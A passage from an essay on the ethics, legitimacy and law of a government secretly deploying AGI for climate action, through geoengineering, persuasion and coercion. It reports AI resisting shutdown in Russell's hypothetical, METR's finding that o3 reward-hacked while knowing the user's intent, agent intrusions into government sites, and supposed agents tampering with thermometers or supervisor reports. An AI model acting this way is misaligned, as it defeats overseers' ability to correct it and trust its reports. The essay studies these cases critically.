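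Cutting emissions has a free-rider problem. Each country hopes others will pay, so the world does too little. Solar geoengineering has what Weitzman calls a free-driver problem. He cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year for offsetting the warming projected for this century, which many governments could afford. The country that wants the most cooling therefore provides it, and because the countries that want less have no cheap way to remove the excess, that one country sets the level for everyone.

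Suppose five countries of equal population would prefer 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 °C of cooling. If each may act freely, the country that wants the most cooling, the "free driver", sets the level for everyone. All five get 1.0 °C, and only one is satisfied. Weitzman assumes that too much cooling is more dangerous than too little, and suggests counting each unit of excess three times as heavily as each unit of shortfall. By that measure, the total loss to the five countries is 10.2 at 1.0 °C of cooling, 1.6 with no cooling, and 1.5 at the best level, 0.1 °C. A complete ban would be almost as good as the ideal policy here, and the free driver's choice would be far worse than either. These preferences are invented, and Weitzman acknowledges that with others the free driver's choice might be better than doing nothing.

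Weitzman proves that, under his assumptions, a voting rule can find the best level of cooling. An increase would need three-quarters of the votes, and a decrease would need only a quarter. In the example, four of the five countries would vote to go from nothing to 0.1 °C, but only three would vote to go from 0.1 to 0.2 °C, so cooling would stop at 0.1 °C. He calls his proposal naive, because countries have very rarely agreed to be bound by international votes. The proof also requires every country to weigh too much cooling against too little in the same way, which he admits is a very strong assumption.

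A free driver may estimate the effects perfectly and still leave most of the world worse off, because it chooses the temperature that suits its own people. Even a flawless AGI would not help with this. The government could use a more accurate forecast to get the climate it wanted, but the other countries would still want a different one.

### Is unilateral geoengineering a myth?

Horton (2011) argues in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism* that the fear of one country acting alone is "largely misplaced" and comes from unexamined assumptions. Given states' actual interests and constraints, he thinks international pressures are more likely to lead to cooperation than to unilateral action.

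This argument has much to support it. Weitzman's model deliberately leaves out payments between countries and any duty not to harm others. A real free driver would have to keep flying for decades while other governments imposed tariffs, withheld loans, closed their airspace or threatened the air bases. Two countries running separate programmes would also interfere with each other's results, which would give them a practical reason to coordinate. The cost of the sulphur and aircraft is therefore a poor guide to the full burden of acting alone. No country has yet tried, which also gives Horton some support, although none has had much opportunity because none has the right aircraft.

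Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, argue that worsening heat and frustration at the world's failure to respond will make unilateral efforts more attractive. They think that many states, and even some non-state groups, could afford to inject particles into the stratosphere, and they find almost no global structures for governing such injections.

The two views are largely compatible, since a government can be strongly tempted to act alone and still be deterred. Whether the temptation or the deterrent is stronger probably depends on how desperate the government is. A country losing tens of thousands of people to each heatwave may care little about tariffs. Deterrence also works only if other countries know who is responsible. They would probably discover the fleet, so Horton's argument applies fairly well to solar geoengineering. It applies much less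 to covert persuasion, because other countries cannot bargain with a government or punish it for a campaign they have not noticed.

### What secrecy does to judgement

Secrecy rules out most of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse. Officials in a secret programme cannot share their estimate with other governments, put the decision to a vote, or submit it to a public body whose job is to refuse. They can still raise their own threshold for acting, but to do that they need to know how many others are in the same position, and other governments with a hidden AGI will not tell them.

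Actors who work in secret also cannot learn from each other's restraint. If nineteen countries could openly cool the planet and none had done so, the twentieth could infer that their experts had probably found something wrong with the idea. If all twenty keep their capabilities and decisions secret, the apparent lack of action could mean that the others are unable to act, have not considered it, or have already started.

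Secrecy further narrows the range of opinion inside the government. Officials decide whom to admit to a classified project, and they have an incentive to choose people who will support it. Ten advisers who rely on the same briefing may add little more than one would. A secret coalition would do somewhat better because several governments could compare estimates, but they too would have joined because they liked the plan. Secrecy also excludes independent critics before the programme begins, when they are most useful.

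### A machine told to fix the carbon dioxide

Suppose the government has judged correctly, and the goal it gives its AGI is one that nearly everyone shares. Russell (2019), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a climate example to explain how the result could still be terrible. Put together from several of his accounts, it goes like this:

1. Officials tell an extremely capable system to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level.
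2. The system searches for the easiest way to reach that level. Human activity is the source of the extra carbon dioxide, so it plans to get rid of the humans.
3. The officials add a rule against killing anyone. As Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, reports Russell's next step, the system might instead convince people to have fewer children, which would eventually leave nobody.
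4. The officials try to turn it off. The system has already taken steps to prevent this, because it could not reach the target if it were off.

The system pursues a fixed goal that omits nearly everything people care about, so it will sacrifice any of those things for a slightly better chance of success. It needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this. Adding rules one at a time helps only with the dangers that somebody has thought of. The BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* describes another of Russell's examples, in which a future climate summit asks an AI to deal with ocean acidification and takes care to avoid a narrow objective. The AI finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

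The carbon dioxide example is flawed as a prediction, because eliminating humanity would end human emissions but would not restore the old atmosphere for a very long time. Weitzman cites calculations by Solomon and colleagues in which about 70% of the peak extra carbon dioxide would remain a century after emissions stopped, and about 40% after a thousand years. A system intelligent enough to defeat humanity would presumably know this and choose a plan that removed carbon dioxide from the air. Whether people survived that plan would still depend on whether the goal gave the system any reason to spare them.

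*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do and say. Such a machine would have a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it thinks a cooling plan has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to people and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine can ask people who know whether the plan is good, it will go ahead only when it is, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, and the machine will ask before acting.

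Secrecy also undermines this remedy, because only a few officials would know enough to answer the machine's questions. Farmers in another country could not tell the machine how a change in rainfall would affect them if they did not know it was considering one. A machine that learned only from the programme's staff might confidently conclude that everybody wanted what the staff wanted.

### But modern systems know what we mean

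A current chatbot asked how to restore carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels will discuss renewable energy, forests and machines that capture carbon. It will not suggest getting rid of humans, and if someone else did, it would explain why the person asking didn't mean that. This is a serious objection to Russell's example as he tells it. Engineers no longer have to write down everything people value, because language models learn much of this from human writing, and companies then train them to follow the intention behind a request.

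The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an early version of this objection. He thought that a program clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replied that the machine might understand those problems and still ignore them, because its goal did not include them. He compared this to a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to drive to certain addresses just because it has become a better driver.

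His reply shows that understanding alone is not enough, but he assumes the machine has a fixed goal that leaves out important things. A system that had learned in training to care about what its users meant would count the harm as a failure. The important question is how reliably training produces such systems, and by 2025 there was evidence on this from real systems.

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, though in under 1% of attempts at a broader set. When METR asked o3 whether one of these solutions followed the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten, so it had cheated even though it could tell what the user wanted.

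The problem persists in newer systems. In 2026, Conger and colleagues reported unauthorised intrusions that affected real US government sites, whereas o3 had only cheated on tests.

None of these systems was working on the climate, and none did anything close to Russell's second step. METR's figures come from test tasks, and news reports cover only the incidents that come to light, so we can't use either to estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. But o3's answers are evidence against the claim that understanding people's intentions is enough, because a capable system can know what it is supposed to do and still break the rules to get a good score.

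A realistic climate failure would therefore look more like an overzealous employee than an exterminator. An agent with the job of increasing support for a carbon tax might break into a newspaper's computers. One judged by the average temperature might interfere with the thermometers, or with the reports its supervisors read. Even a low rate of such behaviour matters in a large programme. If an agent exceeds its authority in one task out of every thousand, and each task is independent, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand tasks is

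1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because in both cases one failure among many opportunities is enough to cause harm. After a public deployment, the newspaper could complain and outside researchers could look for other cases. A secret programme has only its own supervisors to catch failures, and AI developers have already been slow to notice intrusions by their own agents.

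### What could the government undo?

How much these failures matter depends partly on whether the government can reverse them, and the four uses differ greatly in this.

At first, a bad battery design can stay in the laboratory, or a company can recall the batteries, but withdrawing a product after it has spread widely is much harder. Armstrong gives the example of leaded petrol, which went on sale in the 1920s, when governments had little ability to regulate pollution. Countries eventually banned it, but the bans could not undo the harm to children who had already breathed the lead. A government also cannot make people forget a discovery, which matters if the same chemistry has a dangerous use.

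Secret persuasion would be harder to reverse than it looks. A parliament can repeal a carbon tax, but the government could not restore the opinions voters would have formed for themselves, and would have no record of them. Russell worries that a machine designed to satisfy people's preferences might gradually change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A covert campaign would change preferences on purpose, and its success would look like public support. If people found out, they might distrust honest climate messages as well, and repealing the tax would not restore their trust.

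Engineers could restart most of the power stations after an act of coercion, but nobody could bring back a patient who died when a hospital lost power. The government could not undo any retaliation either, and even a threat it never carried out would lead other governments to expect another.

Solar geoengineering is reversible in the sense that the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two if the flights stop. But most of the warming they had been offsetting then returns quickly, which climate scientists call termination shock.

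The size of the shock depends on how much warming the programme is offsetting. The world now warms by roughly 0.25 °C per decade. If a programme offsetting 1 °C stopped suddenly and that warming returned within ten years, temperatures would rise about five times as fast as they do now. Forests, farms and cities would have one decade to adjust to a change that would otherwise take about five. If the operator instead phased the programme out evenly over fifty years, the returning warming would add only 0.2 °C per decade, which is still serious but much easier to adapt to.

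Stopping is safest early, when little hidden warming would return. But that is when the government would know least about whether its programme was working, because the cooling would be too small to separate from ordinary variation. By the time the evidence was clear, stopping quickly would be dangerous. Because carbon dioxide declines slowly, the programme would have to continue for centuries, longer than almost any government has lasted, unless people removed the gas from the air or the operator phased out the flights.

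A sudden stop need not be disastrous, because the particles take months to fall and another country with suitable aircraft could take over before much of the warming came back. An open programme could prepare for such a handover by sharing its designs and keeping spare aircraft in several places. A secret programme would have no partners ready to take over, and a coup, a war or an election could end it before anyone outside knew it existed.

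If other countries found out, they would be angry and want the flights to stop, but an immediate halt might hurt them more than a gradual one. The government could then insist on continuing, and it might be right. Having started without anyone's permission, it could tell other countries that they could not safely refuse. Any country that lost patience and destroyed the air bases would also be acting alone, and would cause termination shock.

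An AGI in charge of the programme would combine the two failures. If it exceeded its authority, the government would naturally want to switch it off, but doing so could also ground the aircraft. The government could switch it off safely only if it had kept enough pilots, engineers and climate scientists to run the programme without the AGI.

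## Whose consent would be needed?

People could object to a secret programme's legitimacy even if it harmed no one. If the government judged the climate correctly, kept its AGI under control and saved a great many lives, some of the people it saved would still question its right to act.

### If it worked

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what people with power over others use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to use it. By power he means one-way control, as when officials can shape a person's prospects, choices or beliefs but the person cannot do the same to them. AI worries him because it lets fewer people exert more of this control over more lives.

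A good result answers only the first question. Lazar accepts that a good enough end can sometimes override the other two, but he thinks a "moral residue" remains, so the government would still have something to answer for. The excuse also fails if the government had a less objectionable way to achieve something comparably good. This condition will be hard for a secret programme to meet, because officials would have to show that they could not have done much the same thing openly.

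Some may object that procedure matters little if the machine makes better decisions. Lazar considers a medical version, in which a patient sensibly prefers a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain. He replies that medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and a shared interest in the patient getting better. A secret climate programme has little of this. Nobody can run a trial on the whole climate, and people cannot trust officials they have never heard of. The shared interest is only partial, since nearly everyone wants fewer deadly heatwaves but countries disagree about the right temperature.

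*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) collects older replies to the idea that knowing more than other people gives someone authority over them. The philosopher David Estlund calls this the "expert/boss fallacy". Joseph Raz is more accommodating. He thinks an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already had good reason to do, and they need not understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its record. An AGI might pass Raz's test one day, but only if people outside the programme could see its record.

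A good result might excuse a government in a desperate case, but it would not give the government a right to rule. Without that right, the government could be excused for acting again only in another emergency with no alternatives.

### What would count as agreeing?

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong complains that writers on geoengineering often demand consent without saying what kind they mean. He describes three kinds. Explicit consent means that people understand a proposal, are free to refuse it, and say yes. Implied consent is inferred from what people do or fail to do. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked under suitable conditions. The first two are forms of actual consent, although the second is a doubtful one. Most people in democracies live under another kind, representative consent, in which they choose someone to decide for them.

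Explicit consent is hard to obtain when the effects are worldwide. Wong doubts that anyone could reach every person affected, or that all of them would agree. Nobody could be fully informed, because the science is uncertain, and nobody could opt out of a change in sunlight.

Reaching people may be the least of these problems. India collected about 640 million votes in six weeks in 2024, and roughly nine exercises of that size would cover the world's adults. But a vote is not explicit consent, because the losers have to live with a result they rejected. If each person had an independent 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all *n* of them agreed would be

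P(everyone agrees) = 0.999^*n*.

If each person independently had a 99.9% chance of consenting, the chance that everyone would consent would be 37% in a village of 1,000 people and about 1 in 22,000 in a town of 10,000. For the whole world it would be effectively zero, however good the plan.

Getting explicit consent from everyone affected is impossible in principle, because many of them are not yet born. About 130 million people are born each year, so by the fifteenth year of the sulphur programme described earlier, nearly two billion people would have been born since it began.

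Implied consent fits a secret programme even less well. David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the ocean. People living under a secret climate programme would have just as little choice, and they also wouldn't know about the programme, so the government couldn't infer from their silence whether they agreed to it.

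Hypothetical consent is the most tempting kind for a secret programme, because officials can claim it without contacting anybody. Surgeons rely on something like it when a patient is unconscious and cannot answer, but the government could ask and has chosen not to. Officials would also have to guess what reasonable people would accept, and the unilateralist's curse applies to that guess too. Hypothetical consent is much better for ruling plans out than for permitting them. A plan that no informed person in a drought-prone country could accept should not go ahead.

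Representatives can consent on behalf of large numbers of people, even when those people disagree. Worldwide consent would require representatives for everyone affected, and there is no world parliament. National governments could sign an agreement instead, but many are not accountable to voters, and a dictator's signature is weak evidence of what the dictator's subjects want.

Wong argues that the demand for explicit consent comes from one particular picture of democracy, which people are free to reject. Another reason for caution is that nobody obtained the world's consent before warming the planet by burning coal. If people applied it evenly, a rule against cooling the planet without unanimous permission would forbid that too.

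### A say for everyone affected

The all-affected principle, a weaker and more workable idea, holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to geoengineering. Its five principles are to regulate geoengineering as a public good, involve the public in decisions, publish the research, have independent experts assess the effects, and settle how to govern the technology before anyone deploys it.

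Under the second principle, researchers should, wherever possible, "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent of" the people their work affects. Notification is the least demanding of these steps, and the team at Alameda did not notify the city. The principles do not amount to a ban on geoengineering. In *Early Geoengineering Governance*, Heyward, Rayner and Savulescu consider it permissible in principle and want rules for it because it could affect everybody.

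Having a say is less than having a veto, but it is unclear how much less. The all-affected principle does not specify whether a country whose rains might fail should count for more than one that would barely notice the change. Wong reports that Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as a guideline for geoengineering research in 2009, but in 2013 rejected the medical version, which relies on individual permission, in favour of political legitimacy. That seems the right direction, because a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else's, whereas if everyone's consent were required, one person could block a change in the climate for the whole world.

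Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute, and that others may override a refusal from those who contributed most to the emissions behind the crisis. A low-lying island state that wanted cooling could fairly say that a large emitter had lost some of its standing to object. But the United States and China, both very large emitters, are among the governments most likely to hold an AGI, and the argument would not justify their overriding a refusal from the island state. It also treats countries as units, although many people in high-emitting countries have emitted very little.

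### The planet saved and turned into a prison

In *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2021) asks whether AI can save the planet and whether people would have to give up their political freedom for it. The book opens with a story, which Ritter (2022) retells in a review, *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change*. A man whom some would call a fighter for a green future and others an eco-terrorist leaves prison after twenty years. He is delighted to find that his side has won and that nature has recovered. Then he learns that, to prevent a catastrophe, smart technology directly controls and manipulates what people do, which has turned the beautiful green world outside into one large prison.

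The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people need an all-powerful ruler, the Leviathan, to save them from a war of all against all. A green Leviathan would be an AI that saves people from climate change by making the decisions, because they would otherwise wreck their own planet. Coeckelbergh (2023), in *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, compares it to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks free will is a burden and that the Church should relieve people of it. Coeckelbergh calls the green Leviathan science fiction, but uses it to clarify a dilemma. Climate change gets worse if everyone does as they please, but an authoritarian AI would destroy people's freedom, even though it might deal with the climate.

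Nudging means arranging choices so that people tend to pick the better one, for instance by making the meatless meal the easiest to order. People can still order steak, so they keep their negative freedom, or freedom from interference. Coeckelbergh objects that nudging bypasses people's reasoning and lets somebody else decide what is good for them. That takes away their positive freedom, which here means being in charge of oneself. He suggests that covert manipulation has no place in a liberal democracy.

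In the same essay, though, he says that dealing with climate change seems to need both coercion and nudging. The two remarks are compatible if citizens know about the nudges and have had a chance to reject them, so the main issue may be consent rather than nudging itself. AGI would make such consent harder to get, because anyone can see which dish comes first on a canteen menu, but other people can't inspect a message that a machine has written for one reader.

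Coeckelbergh's own solution is a broader idea of freedom. Following Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, he defines it by what people are able to do, such as live a long life, live with others and take part in politics. Taxes and regulations can then increase freedom as well as limit it, and institutions are more than a necessary evil. He wants climate policy to come from democratic cooperation, including at the global level, and thinks AI could help people coordinate.

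A government with a secret AGI could try to use Coeckelbergh's account of freedom to justify acting in secret. If living a long life is part of freedom, a hidden programme that prevents deadly heat makes people freer. Coeckelbergh can reply that taking part in politics is also part of freedom, but this works only if governments may not trade participation for longer lives. His account needs a firm rule about that trade more than it needs additional freedoms.

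Ritter raises a more practical doubt. He asks whether strong, democratic global institutions are politically possible at all, and admits that Coeckelbergh's ideas may seem unrealistic. The record of climate talks supports him. But even if nobody can build a legitimate world authority, that doesn't entitle a single state to act as one. The state could still do a good deal within its own borders, and make agreements with smaller groups of countries on matters that affect only them.

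### Authority that nobody can see

A government might say that voters had already authorised the deployment, including its secrecy. Lazar's reply begins with a hypothetical town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and tells each one privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger claiming to be a constable orders you to pick up some rubbish. Neither you nor the bystanders can tell whether the stranger has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

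He calls the missing element publicity, meaning that people must be able to find out that those who govern them follow the rules and have a right to govern. He compares authorisation to consent in three respects. Neither is worth much if people don't know what they are agreeing to. Other people need to know whether it has been given, as when a neighbour sees someone driving off in your car and wonders whether to intervene. And people must be able to withdraw it, which they cannot do if they don't know what is happening in their name.

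Someone whose life the programme saved may have no complaint on their own account. But Lazar thinks that unauthorised power wrongs the whole community, because its members have a right to decide together who exercises power over them. On this view, the community could still have a complaint even if every survivor were grateful.

The government also couldn't fix the problem by collecting individual signatures. Lazar makes this point about people who accept a digital platform's terms. Their consent harms others, since data about one person reveals things about another, and it means little when they have no reasonable alternative. Both points apply more strongly to the climate, which no one can opt out of sharing.

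Lazar does allow some secrecy. An army that uses AI against an enemy need not explain its decisions to the enemy, but it must explain them to its own people's representatives, in a secure setting if necessary. This is probably the best philosophical support for a classified AGI programme, and it would justify keeping secret the system's design, its location and perhaps much of its work. It would not justify all the secrecy of the feared deployment. Citizens know that they have an army and what it is for, even if they never see its plans. And the people kept out of the secure room in Lazar's example are adversaries, whereas a farmer abroad whose rainfall might change is not an enemy and has no representative there.

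### Letting the public write the rules

Citizens might instead agree in advance to rules the AI must follow. Anthropic already trains its models on a written set of principles it calls a constitution. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, considers this a promising start with two shortcomings. The first is an opacity deficit, since people can read the principles but cannot see how the model reached a particular decision. The second is a political community deficit, since a private company chose the principles and no self-governing public debated them.

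Abiri proposes that the public write the constitution used to train AI models, through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would then be required, or given strong incentives, to use it when training every leading model in a jurisdiction, whether a company or the government runs the model. He calls this a thought experiment because it assumes that such training works as its developers claim. That is a large assumption, since OpenAI's o3 could recognise what a user wanted and cheat anyway.

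A public constitution could let people consent to general rules for AGI without having to hear about each use. It might forbid an AI to manipulate voters in secret, and the ban could apply to classified systems as well as public ones. But a government could avoid the ban by using one of the "helpful-only" versions described earlier. Abiri wants the constitution to express the shared values of a particular political community, which is a strength within that community but gives people in other countries no reason to accept decisions about their weather.

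Democracies also hand power to unelected bodies, such as central banks and constitutional courts. Rost says this works because voters or legislators can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. He tests a superintelligence with limited authority against six conditions for good government and finds it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, the limits on its authority and the arrangement's ability to survive a crisis. He thinks the other two require new ideas in political theory, because citizens could not understand the machine's reasons and would be permanently at the mercy of something far more capable than them.

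An AGI is a less extreme case. Human experts could follow much of its reasoning if they had enough time, so the ordinary theory of delegation applies fairly well. But they may not have enough time, because thousands of copies working day and night could make more decisions in a week than a committee could read in a year. The committee would then have to choose which ones to examine.

### What people say when someone asks

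Research on how people react to AI in government gives some idea of what consent might depend on. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment that analysed answers from 1,198 people in an online sample matched to the British population by sex, age and politics. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Each description was randomly chosen to show either people doing the work or AI doing it with clear benefits. Some of the AI versions also included a paragraph on one of three risks: that the government would become dependent on AI, that nobody could effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it made them.

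When the description stressed only the benefits, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. But people's sense that they were losing control over important decisions also rose, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. In standardised terms, the rise in trust (0.36) was somewhat larger than the rise in felt loss of control (0.25). Wuttke and colleagues predicted the rise in trust before collecting any data but made no prediction about control, so the finding on control especially needs repeating.

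The descriptions that named a risk had much larger effects. The sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to around 5.4, and trust fell below its level in the human version. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI. Some of the drop in trust may come from reading criticism, because none of the versions spelled out the faults of human officials. People who wait months for officials to process a tax refund might also feel that anonymous forces control their lives.

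None of this research was about AGI, the climate or secrecy, and participants answered minutes after reading about imaginary cases. Still, the results suggest that people's approval can rise while their sense of control falls. A government that treated high trust as a sign of consent could be misreading people who liked the service but felt they had no say in it. People couldn't react in either way to a secret deployment until someone revealed it, and they would then probably learn about its benefits and risks together.

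In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 US adults more directly who should decide about advanced AI. The institute campaigns on the issue, which is a reason to read its summaries carefully. The polling firm's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that respondents read a description of each technology that mentioned arguments on both sides. They most often chose international scientific organisations to determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, followed closely by national regulatory agencies, then independent scientific organisations, and then the companies building the technology. The 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can do put the companies first.

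These answers complicate the philosophers' picture, since many Americans seem content to leave the decision to unelected experts. That need not conflict with Lazar's view, because he objects to experts appointing themselves, not to the public appointing them. The poll also shows why climate change is such an attractive justification, since 66% of respondents thought addressing it was a good reason to develop expert-level AI and only 15% thought it a bad one. But 63% thought a massive concentration of wealth and power, which a secret government programme would also risk, was a good reason not to develop it.

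On 22 October 2025, three days after publishing the survey, the institute launched a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signatories want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), has the full text. More than 133,000 people have signed, according to Rost.

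The statement does not define strong buy-in or specify which public must give it. The institute surveyed 2,000 people in one country, yet Anthony Aguirre, who runs it, says in the press release that AI developers have never asked humanity whether their work is acceptable and adds, "We did". Max Tegmark, its president, says 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option. About 16% were willing to see superhuman AI developed through normal business or faster. The ban also covers only superintelligence, so a government could use an AGI on the climate without breaching it. A secret programme would still violate the spirit of the buy-in condition, because people can't support something they don't know about.

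### The case for not asking

Some people would say that this asks too much of the public, which probably knows too little to give informed consent to an AGI's plan to alter the stratosphere. Only 24% of Bryson Gillette's respondents did well on its quiz about what AI can already do. Half of the Americans whom Buck and colleagues surveyed were unsure whether their government was already spraying chemicals to cool the planet.

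The public's ignorance is a good reason not to settle the details by referendum, but it does little to justify secrecy, which would leave people knowing even less. Officials also lack knowledge, particularly about how other people live. Rost cites the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that a varied group of people reasoning together can outperform individual experts. Citizens' assemblies try to use this by giving ordinary people time, evidence and a chance to question specialists.

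Another objection is that governments act without specific consent every day. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, mortgages cost more in America and debts cost more in poor countries, without a vote in either place. This is the best of the counter-arguments, because it shows that most people already accept a looser standard than consent. Within the US, that standard still includes some accountability, since Congress created the Federal Reserve, set its task and can change its powers, and the bank announces its decisions.

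The comparison helps the government more when applied to people abroad. Foreigners never authorised the Federal Reserve but are still affected by its decisions, so powerful states routinely affect others without giving them a say. But a common practice can still be unfair. Lazar also argues that the demands of legitimacy grow with the stakes, and the stakes are higher in deliberately changing the world's rainfall than in changing loan rates by a quarter-point. Other countries can also adjust their own interest rates in response, but they have no easy way to undo the cooling.

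### When representatives would be enough

Billions of people cannot each consent, so representatives would have to authorise any deployment. Their approval would be enough if they knew what they were approving, had the power to stop it, and spoke for the people who would bear the effects. The public would also need to know that the programme existed and what it was for, so that voters could judge how their representatives had handled it. An emergency might justify a quicker vote, but in most emergencies there would still be time for a vote by representatives who could refuse.

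Using an AGI to search for better batteries or cleaner steel could easily meet this standard. An elected legislature could openly approve the project and set its limits, and a committee could monitor the work in private. People abroad would lose nothing they had a claim to. Few of them would expect a vote on another country's laboratory research, although they would have a stake in whether the AGI was safe.

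A legislature could not properly authorise covert persuasion of its own voters. The legislature's authority comes from their judgement, so a government that secretly altered that judgement would be creating its own mandate. A legislature could approve an attack on foreign power stations as it approves a war, but its approval would show at most that the government had acted properly towards its own citizens.

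Solar geoengineering would need the broadest agreement. The US Congress represents about 4% of the world's people, and all the rich democracies together would represent only a small minority. Representatives of most of the people affected would have to take part, including those from countries that expected to lose rain, and they would need a rule for settling disagreements before the first flight. Unelected governments would have to be included too. Their agreement is weaker evidence of what their people want, but excluding them would leave those people unrepresented.

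It must also be possible to withdraw authorisation, which is most difficult with solar geoengineering because stopping the flights suddenly after several decades would cause termination shock. The first agreement would therefore have to include a way of phasing them out and the money to do it. Otherwise, people born later would be unable to end the programme safely, even if they voted to.

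## Which laws would apply today?

No statute or treaty specifically covers a secret AGI programme for the climate. A government that started one in December 2026 would face separate rules on its own use of AI, on the companies that build AI, on secret operations and on the atmosphere. Most of these rules require some disclosure, and most have an exemption for national security. American law matters most because American companies own most of the leading models.

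### What American agencies must disclose

A 2022 law requires US civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The 2025 inventory has about 3,600 entries, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also leaves out uses that other agencies keep from the public, such as those for national security, as FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* explains.

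Basic and applied research is generally exempt too, unless the agency intends to build a tool for its own use. A civilian department could therefore use an AGI to look for a better battery and leave it off the list without classifying the work. Agencies have disagreed about what counts as research. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, and its spokeswoman attributed the increase to changes in reporting.

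A government can also run such research openly. In November 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) announced a programme in which the Department of Energy would connect supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data to speed up discovery with AI.

Stricter rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to test these systems before using them, assess their effects, train staff, build in fail-safes and give people a way to appeal. A system that set the dose of particles in the stratosphere would surely qualify, although it is hard to see how anyone could appeal against its effects on the weather.

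Agencies had to comply by 3 April 2026 or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline, and a few appear to have missed it, according to *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, one of the department's units decided that an identity-checking tool was not high-impact after all, gave no reason, and deleted what it had written about managing the risks. The public already knew about all of these systems.

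The memorandum does not apply to "national security systems". Federal law defines these to include systems for intelligence work and military command, and any system that the government keeps classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Classifying a climate system on those grounds would therefore exempt it from the high-impact rules. Under the executive order on classification, an official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, and must not classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. But the officials who want the secrecy usually apply this test themselves.

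The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but it exempts properly classified ones. An agency may even refuse to confirm that a record exists. This is called a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine while pretending to mine the seabed. Some exchanges with AI may leave no record to request. In August 2026 the National Archives advised that agencies need not apply the usual record-keeping rules to AI use for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). That advice could hardly cover a whole climate programme, but it might cover an official's early questions about one.

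Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, has much less effect than any of these rules. It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence", according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The new term keeps the old statutory meaning for now, so it covers quite ordinary software. The order creates no duty to disclose anything and no right that anyone could enforce in court.

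The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, so the proposal was due in late November. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be made public. Only Congress could adopt the definition. In the meantime, the order may unintentionally add to the fear, because a federal web page about an agency's "Super Intelligence" may describe a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms.

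### Europe's rules for governments

The European Union's AI Act binds public bodies as well as companies. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A covert campaign for a carbon tax would be deceptive, but a regulator would also have to show the harm, and voting for a carbon tax does not obviously injure the voter. Under a more useful rule, which took effect in August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

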